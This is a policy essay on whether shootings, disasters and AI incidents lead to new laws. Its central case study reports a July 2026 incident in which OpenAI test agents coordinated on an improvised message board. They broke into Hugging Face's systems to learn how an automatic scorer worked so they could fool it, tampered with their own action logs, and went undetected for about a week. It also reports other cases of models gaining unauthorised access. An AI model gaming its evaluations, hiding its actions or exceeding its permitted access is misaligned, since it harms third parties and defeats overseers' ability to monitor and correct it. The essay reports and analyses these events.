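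The finding that the number of tighter laws didn't change is less certain. For Democratic legislatures, the margin of error allows for a rise or fall of about a quarter. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to tighter laws under both parties, but that result is based on only eleven cases. The two readers disagreed about nearly half of the laws. After dropping these and the neutral or unclear ones, Luca and colleagues could use only 37% of the laws to study whether gun policy became tighter or looser. Because their method compares states, it also can't detect a national response, such as every state passing a law after one notorious shooting.

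The data end in 2014, and the politics have changed since. During most of the period, gun rights supporters were much better organised than gun control supporters, whose groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that organising around the issue had increased, and that he expected advocates of stricter control to be well informed and "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue was in the news. A study of the years since 2014 might find more tightening of gun laws.

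Only about one gun bill in six became law over the whole period. Shootings had a large and reliable effect on the number of bills introduced, but their effect on which bills passed was weaker and often in the opposite direction. This is a good reason to be wary of the flurry of bills that follows a technology incident. Legislators can introduce a bill within days to show concern, and they lose very little if it dies in committee.

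### Four kinds of disaster

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that each kind has its own politics. He tried to explain how much attention an event gets in terms of its news coverage, its damage and deaths, how widely its effects reach, how many groups speak up about it, and whether they favour or oppose existing policy. These factors explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he says this is because there is more "politics" in earthquakes.

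By politics he means organised people with opinions about policy. Seismologists and structural engineers work on earthquakes all the time, and they want research money and better building codes. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977, so after each new earthquake they could argue about whether the programme was working. No comparable group pressed Congress to prevent hurricane damage. People who came to Congress after a hurricane were more likely to want relief money for their districts, and they asked for more after worse storms. Few people opposed these requests, so there was little argument about how to prevent the damage next time.

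Oil spills and nuclear accidents both set environmental groups against an industry, but by the time of Three Mile Island the two sides were so entrenched that the accident changed few minds. A well-organised policy community therefore isn't enough. Reform seems to need a group that wants a particular change and opponents who are, at least temporarily, on the defensive. The gun study fits this account, since the better-organised side gained laws after shootings.

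This evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers only four categories of disaster in one country, and they differ in other ways that could explain the results. For example, someone is responsible for an oil spill but not for a hurricane. Still, the comparison suggests that forecasters should consider who will take part in the hearing, as well as how bad the incident was.

### From recurring hazards to a new technology

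These studies mostly cover recurring events in places where governments already have policies for them. A flood agency learns little from another flood. Legislators might learn much more from the first serious incident with a new technology, and they might have few existing rules to defend, so reform could be more likely than the studies suggest. The Hyogo ratings in particular measure small improvements to an existing programme, which is different from writing a first law.

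Other differences could make policy change less likely. Unlike a natural disaster, a rogue AI outbreak would involve companies that develop and host AI agents, and they would have strong reasons to resist new rules, as the oil and nuclear industries did. An outbreak also might not get the attention that wars and terrorist attacks get, even though humans had built the agents. Alexandrova grouped industrial accidents with natural disasters, and that group reached the agenda only 0.5% of the time.

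An outbreak that killed nobody might not have appeared in these studies. Shootings counted only if they killed at least four people. The disaster database that Alexandrova and Nohrstedt and colleagues used includes an event only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. So nobody has a base rate for frightening incidents that do little direct harm, and the first outbreak could well be one.

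None of this evidence gives a percentage that a forecaster could apply to AI. The closest is the 2% figure for crises abroad, which concerns discussion at a summit. It is still reasonable to start by assuming that an incident chosen without knowing its outcome will probably not lead to a binding rule. Anyone who argues that some feature makes reform likely then has to show that incidents with that feature lead to reform more often than incidents without it.

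The forecaster should also decide beforehand what would count as reform, because an incident can lead to looser rules as well as stricter ones. A legislature alarmed by runaway AI agents might restrict their release. It might instead relax the rules for companies that build them, reasoning, as Texas did about guns in schools, that the best protection against dangerous agents is more agents in trusted hands.

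## What did the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't find out until about a week later. It is the closest real case to a rogue AI outbreak. Many people called it a warning shot, and Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw it as the first real instance of AI escaping its developers' control. A Senate hearing, several bills and a lawsuit followed, and OpenAI changed its safety rules, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

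### What the agents did

OpenAI gave its models a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym to measure how well they could attack software. It left off some of the safeguards on its public models because these would have hidden what the models could do. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the break-in.

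Some of the problems were so hard that the experts who wrote them suspected they had no solution, and the agents' messages were mostly about the hardest ones. OpenAI at first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. After examining about 1,300 transcripts, the research groups METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Within hours of finding each other on the board, the agents could already produce an answer to any problem, but they couldn't make it look as if they had earned the answers honestly. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

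The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI found that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the attack begins |
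| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI system has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
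| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |

When OpenAI's agents escaped, Hugging Face noticed first and went public while OpenAI still thought it might be a victim too. OpenAI admitted responsibility about a day after it had the evidence. It therefore didn't have the head start a developer might expect, and the incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well.

OpenAI had more control over when the rest of the story came out. Its staff described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page one the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, although the activity went back to May.

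### Why it was not an outbreak

The agents were part of an OpenAI test and depended on computing power that OpenAI could cut off. They used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data, but nothing in OpenAI (2026) suggests that a model was running on anyone else's machines. Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies' security teams spoke. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had led the attack.

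The incident resembled an outbreak in one way, because nobody controlled the agents for several days. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. If the agents had been able to run elsewhere, a week might have been long enough for them to get established.

The attack was also over before the public heard of it. Reporters had no rising number of copies to follow, and nobody was waiting to learn whether the companies would regain control. The response is therefore weak evidence about how governments would react to an ongoing outbreak.

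### The cases that came out afterwards

Other cases came out over the following months. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI kept a running list on a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It had published 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

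In one of these cases, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, whereas the public heard of the Hugging Face attack within days. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

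These disclosures may have made a fluke look like a trend, as the second plane crash did in Kingdon's account. They also gave the public a kind of running count, although OpenAI was counting its own cases. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that companies may never report many incidents.

### How the industry responded

The first organised campaign came from companies that feared new restrictions. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. The following Monday, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. The models in the attack were closed, but the companies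 were worried because many people expected open ones to be capable of the same thing within three to six months (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

Birkland would have predicted this quick defence of existing policy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also defended openness, saying the incident proved that AI safety depends on it and on broad access. So the most obvious victim was not calling for the restrictions that many safety advocates wanted.

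OpenAI immediately tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its research. It later said it was monitoring its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026).

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a new incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI's own account, sets out the rules it has adopted since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

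These may well be the most important practical changes so far. They address the failures that let the July attack go unnoticed, and OpenAI made them faster than any legislature could have acted. But they are voluntary and apply only to OpenAI, which can change them at any time. The September incident also suggests that the first round of controls wasn't enough.

### Congress and the courts

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, seven weeks after the company's admission. He cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator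 is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. The same week, Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a regulator set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that lawmakers also seemed to be reacting to an announcement two days earlier by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, that he was resigning because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly.

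OpenAI's admission in July evidently wasn't enough by itself to prompt this response. The letters came two weeks after the detailed reports of 26 August, which revealed how many agents took part and how they had tried to cover up what they were doing. When an investigation keeps producing new facts, legislators may have several occasions to act on the same event.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Altman's absence meant that senators couldn't question him, but it also left others to explain the incident. Oil companies had been similarly reluctant to testify after the Exxon Valdez spill.

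The discussion soon moved beyond Hugging Face. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Other witnesses talked about AI that improves itself and about attacks on water utilities. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, feared that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted this because he could not see the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so heavily, letting rogue agents operate freely. Birkland found that the debate after the attacks of September 2001 widened in the same way.

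By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that it had broken the state's computer access law. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, the order would bind OpenAI but not other developers, and it would not count as reform.

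### Regulators outside the United States

The European Union could start asking questions under a law it already had, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission. That date had been in the Act from the start and was unrelated to the incident.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

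Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales. However, the AI Act exempts research, and the agents in both incidents escaped during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies.

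Australia was still planning its response in November. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

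### Did public opinion change?

Several polls taken before or after the incident asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, but comparing their results by date may not show a real trend. The earlier polls are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026). The later ones are a poll of registered voters described by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development* and an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

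| Poll | When | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 63% |
| YouGov | May | AI advancement is moving too fast | 71% |
| Poll in Gold | September | AI is moving too fast | About half |
| AP-NORC | October | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |

The apparent fall in concern in this table is more likely to come from pollsters asking different questions of different groups than from the incident reassuring people. Pew, for example, let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", well above the AP-NORC figure. Such polling choices can shift a result by ten points, and the incident's effect might have been smaller than that.

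A better test is a question that one pollster has repeated in the same words. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, two months after the incident, the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. The rise in pessimism about AI therefore came before the incident.

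That is the best before-and-after evidence on opinion, but a person could become much more afraid of escaped agents and still give the same answer about everyday life. Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the incident changed these figures.

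*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The incident may account for some of the increase, but so may anything else that happened in the nearly two years between the surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. The share who are mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since. It was still 52% in late June 2026, just before the incident, which gives Pew's next survey a good baseline.

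Polls like these measure opinion, and people can hold an opinion on an issue for years without giving it much attention. In Gold's poll, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Weekly counts of news stories would better show how quickly interest in the incident rose and fell.

### How far the response got

The incident clearly drew attention and reached the agenda. Adoption and enforcement are less straightforward.

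| Outcome | Reached by early December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | Extensive news coverage, though general opinion of AI hardly changed |
| Agenda | Yes | Senators' letters and hearing, bills in Congress |
| Adoption | No | No new federal law or EU rule in response |
| Enforcement | First steps, under existing laws | EU requests for information, a private lawsuit in California |

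The incident is unlikely to have caused the law Illinois enacted that July, which requires independent audits of large AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Both chambers had to pass the bill before the governor could sign it, and OpenAI did not admit its role in the incident until 21 July.

The EU's case shows that the four outcomes don't have to come in order. If a government adopts a general rule before an accident, the accident can lead to enforcement without another vote. Reformers in the United States have to get through the stage where most responses to disasters stall.

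But it is too early to call the American response a failure. The Oil Pollution Act passed about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and Birkland follows events for roughly two years. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's admission.

The politics also changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because of competition with China.

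### What else could explain the response?

Fears about AI and jobs were rising before the July incident. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% said AI would decrease the number of jobs available. People who fear for their jobs may support stricter rules for AI whether or not they have heard of the incident. In an October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority.

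The election is also a poor measure of the incident's effect. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer's post-election analysis found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The new majority may make a law possible, but voters did not necessarily elect it because of runaway agents.

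Party loyalty may account for some of the change in opinion. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". The two polls aren't strictly comparable, but Democrats and Republicans answered the same question in each, so wording is less likely to explain the wider gap. The incident may have alarmed Democrats more, or Republicans may have been following a president who opposes a slowdown. Opinion on AI may be starting to split along party lines, as it did on nuclear power, which would make a law harder to pass.

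The developers' own warnings are harder to separate from the incident. By October the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The July attack may have prompted some of those calls, and if so, they are one way it influenced policy. But when Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that no incident had prompted the decision.

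The incident most clearly influenced the actions that referred to it. Hawley and Van Hollen cited it in their letters, the lawsuit is about the attack itself, and the AI Office asked about it directly. Without the incident, these actions would be unlikely to have taken the same form. It did not create voters' general unease about AI, which already existed in the spring.

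## Does an incident need identifiable victims?

The main victim of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a company. If voters and legislators respond mostly to people they can picture, that might help explain why Congress hasn't yet passed a law. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to respond more strongly to one known person than to a statistic about many. They have mostly studied it by asking people for donations, and the evidence for it has weakened a great deal over the past ten years. But victims and their families can testify, sue and lobby, which donation experiments don't measure.

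### From Schelling's girl to Rokia

In a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people respond more strongly to a known victim than to anonymous ones. If a six-year-old girl needed thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, strangers would swamp the post office with small donations. If they heard instead that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more deaths, few would donate. Those deaths would be just as real, but nobody could know in advance who would die.

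Real cases seem to support him. In 1987 Americans gave over $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. But the donors knew a lot about her and may have responded to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to remove such details. In one experiment they asked people to help pay for a needy family's house. Some read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, yet people gave more when the charity had already made its choice.

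The best-known experiments came a few years later, in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid people sitting alone at a Pennsylvania university $5, in one-dollar bills, to fill in a survey about technology. They also gave each person an envelope and a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Another had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger.

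| What people read | Average gift, first experiment (121 people) | Average gift, third experiment (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Rokia's story, after a short lesson on the effect | $1.36 | Not tested |
| Rokia's story together with the statistics | Not tested | $1.43 |

Rokia's story more than doubled the average gift, but only when people read the story on its own. People who learned about this effect gave less to Rokia but no more to the millions. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic also gave Rokia less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought could weaken the sympathy her story aroused, and that statistics aroused little sympathy to begin with.

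### How much of the effect survives

The two letters differed in more than the number of victims. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help. The other was a list of facts, some of them about adults. Any of these differences could have affected how much people gave.

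Hart and colleagues therefore wrote appeals that were much more alike. In one experiment, 1,085 Americans read almost the same text about either Rokia or girls across Kenya, with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. In another, 924 Americans read about one poor mother, five mothers, millions, or one together with the millions. The number of victims made no clear difference to people's feelings, how much they would donate, or their support for government help. The experiments were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.11, but could have missed a smaller one.

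Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help, compared with about 6% for the choice of letter in the first Rokia experiment. The effect seemed reliable mainly for a single victim or for appeals much like Rokia's, with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame and a request for money. One of the largest studies in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

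Even the 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies, corrected for this bias, and got an average of 0.002. On their calculation, the results were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also repeated the Rokia research with new participants and found no effect. In another classic experiment, with 120 participants, people had offered more for one named sick child than for a group of eight, but a replication with 1,835 participants failed to reproduce the result.

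The identifiable victim effect has very little support as a general rule about donations. Participants in the sick-child replication only imagined having $5 to give, so a small effect on real donations is still possible. But Hart and colleagues cite a test with mailed charity letters that found no difference either. One photograph is therefore unlikely to do much for a campaign by itself.

### Do victims' stories win votes for a bill?

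Identifiable victims might not affect support for a policy the way they affect charitable giving. In experiments by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, people were less supportive of welfare after a story about one poor person than after statistics about poverty, perhaps because the story led them to hold that person responsible. In an experiment on immigration policy, *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) found that identifying the victims in a news story increased support for helping them only among readers who were very similar to them.

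Victims' stories seem to help more in experiments that imitate a vote on a bill. *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which Krystia Reed and colleagues gave people a proposed law with or without the story of a victim who had inspired it. Nearly 80% of those who read about a teenager killed by an intoxicated driver supported monitoring parolees for alcohol and drugs, compared with about 60% of those who read only the bill. All the students who read about a girl's suicide voted for a bill to restrict solitary confinement for young people, compared with about three-quarters of those who didn't read about her.

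These experiments compared a story with plain legal text, so they don't show that one victim is more persuasive than statistics about many. Some of the students who opposed the solitary confinement bill had misread it as promoting the practice, and nobody who read the girl's story made that mistake. So the story worked partly by making the bill clearer. A similar story could help a technical AI bill a good deal, since few voters know what a rule on containing agents would do.

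In a third experiment, putting a victim's name on the bill without telling the story had little effect. But in a survey of 1,000 American adults reported by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, naming a distracted-driving law after a victim increased support for it overall, although the increase depended on the victim's age, race and gender.

Legislators may be harder to persuade. *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support* (Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach, 2015) tested messages on 496 state legislators from 49 states. The messages argued that obesity is partly due to "food deserts", poor areas without a supermarket nearby. The legislators raised about twice as many objections to a story about one individual as to one about a whole community. Adding a national map of food deserts to the individual's story removed the difference. But none of the messages made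 legislators clearly more supportive than colleagues who saw no message.

Adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations, but here statistics made a personal story harder to dismiss as atypical. A campaigner who brings a victim to a hearing should probably also say how many similar cases there are.

### What families do after the news moves on

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs about a victim once, whereas real victims and their relatives may campaign for years. *What's in a Name?* (Fanarraga, 2020) examined 47 federal laws named after victims and enacted between 1990 and 2019. The laws honoured 63 people, and in 71% of cases the victims or their families had campaigned for legislation.

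On average, almost five years passed between the harm and the first bill to use the victim's name. The average is 3.7 years without Emmett Till, who was murdered in 1955 and whose law passed in 2008. By then most of the initial public attention would have gone. John Walsh, whose six-year-old son Adam was murdered in 1981, founded a national centre for missing children and presented a television programme about wanted criminals. Congress named laws after Adam in 2003 and 2006.

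A campaign can begin with a faulty product as well as a crime. Sixteen-month-old Danny Keysar died in 1998 when a portable cot collapsed at his childcare centre. The manufacturer had recalled the cot five years earlier, but nobody at the centre knew. His parents sued the companies involved and founded a charity for product safety, and in 2008 Congress passed a law, named after Danny, on notifying owners of recalls.

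The idea for a law doesn't always come from the victim's story. Fanarraga found that 26 of the 47 laws had failed earlier as bills with much the same content but no victim's name, and in three cases the first bill came before the harm. Republicans had introduced six unsuccessful bills since 1999 to make harming a fetus a separate federal crime. In 2003, after the murder of Laci Peterson, who was eight months pregnant, they added her name and her unborn son's to the bill, and it became law within a year.

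Fanarraga reads this as evidence that legislators mostly use victims to pass laws they already wanted. They may well do so, but many laws pass only after several attempts, whether or not they are named after a victim, and her list leaves out the named bills that failed. The named laws took longer to pass than the average law, 286 days compared with 213, so a victim's name doesn't seem to make Congress act faster.

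### The deaths behind California's chatbot law

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His death wasn't a focusing event at first, because almost nobody outside his family knew about the chatbot. It became national news in October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company.

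Three months later, State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. Garcia campaigned for it and testified in Sacramento. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The bill had already passed the state Senate when they sued, so his death can't have inspired it, though the lawsuit came shortly before the final votes in September. That month Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

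Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, nearly 20 months after Sewell's death and just under a year after his mother's lawsuit. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to software if users might otherwise think it was a person, and to keep procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. Companies must also send users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

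The family's role is unusually clear in this case. Without Garcia's lawsuit, the public might never have linked her son's death to a chatbot, and the bill would have lacked its best-known witness. She was influential because she brought new information, told a court and two legislatures about it, and was still campaigning a year later. People's instinctive preference for one victim over many contributed little to her influence.

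### The Grok images and the European ban

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many women publicly objected to images of themselves, and one, the commentator Ashley St. Clair, sued xAI in January.

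The EU's ban on "nudification" apps entered into force about seven months later, on 27 July 2026, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Companies have had to comply since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

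The victims' role is harder to trace than Garcia's. They were real people in recognisable photographs, but most Europeans could not have named any of them, and the size of the estimate probably alarmed legislators as much as any individual story did. The ban on the apps also had a fast route into law because legislators could add it to the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed that package in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its rules. It also gave the industry a delay it had wanted, until December 2027 or August 2028, in meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

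### Was it the victims?

| | Teenagers' deaths | Grok images | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known from | October 2024 | About new year 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main victims | Two teenagers and their families | Women and children in photographs | Companies |
| What the victims did | Sued, testified, campaigned | Objected publicly; at least one sued | Hugging Face reported the attack and defended open AI |
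| Binding law | October 2025, after about 12 months | July 2026, after about 7 months | None after four and a half months |

Laws followed the two cases with human victims, but none has yet followed the break-in, which had none. The break-in is also the most recent case, so lawmakers have had less time to respond. Four and a half months after Garcia's lawsuit, California had only a bill, and at the same point after the Grok scandal, the European ban was not yet in force. If Congress still hasn't acted by the summer of 2027, the comparison will be stronger evidence that human victims matter.

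Child protection was also a settled cause long before either case. Almost nobody defends sexual images of children, and governments had already begun to act on fake sexual images of adults. In 2024 the EU told its member states to make sharing them without consent a crime. In 2025 Congress passed a law that requires platforms to remove such images, and only two members of the House voted against it. People who want rules for runaway agents still have to persuade others that the harm is real and that government should deal with it, which supporters of these measures didn't have to do.

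The remedies were also narrow, and two California bills help show how much that mattered. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill, on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom said it might amount to a total ban on minors using them. Both bills responded to teenagers' deaths, so the existence of identifiable victims doesn't explain why only one became law.

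Industry resistance probably explains part of it. Technology companies lobbied hard against AB 1064. They had less to fear from SB 243, which legislators had softened so much that some child-safety groups withdrew their support. AB 1064 was both stricter and more strongly opposed, so its veto doesn't show whether the strictness or the opposition mattered more. The European ban faced even less resistance, since few respectable companies want to defend an app that makes fake nude images of strangers. A rule on agents, by contrast, would affect a product that most large AI companies sell.

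Mass shootings provide similar evidence. They leave named victims, and the families often campaign for years, but Luca and colleagues found no clear increase in stricter state gun laws afterwards. Sympathetic victims may not be enough to change policy where opponents are organised and the remedy is contested.

An AI law can also pass without victims. Two weeks before he signed SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 was not prompted by a disaster or publicly associated with a grieving family.

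### When the victims are organisations

Organisations have some advantages over families. They can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they can document an attack in detail, as Hugging Face did.

But a company that develops AI, or depends on companies that do, has reasons not to ask for strict rules. Hugging Face didn't ask for any, and an advocacy group, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI. A company may also prefer to settle quietly so that its customers don't learn that someone got into its systems, a concern Garcia didn't have.

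A larger outbreak could also harm individuals, for example if agents took over a hospital's servers and delayed someone's operation, or stole a family's savings. A victim like this would make the danger easier to explain to a committee, particularly alongside a count of similar cases. The chance of reform would probably rise much more if the victim or a relative asked for a specific rule and kept asking for three or four years.

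## Does the harm have to be large or vivid?

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter federal safety rules, although its radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. So an accident can bring reform without doing much physical harm. It is harder to say what it needs instead, because people who call an accident "serious" may be thinking of its size, its vividness or its signal value, meaning what it suggests about the risk of future accidents.

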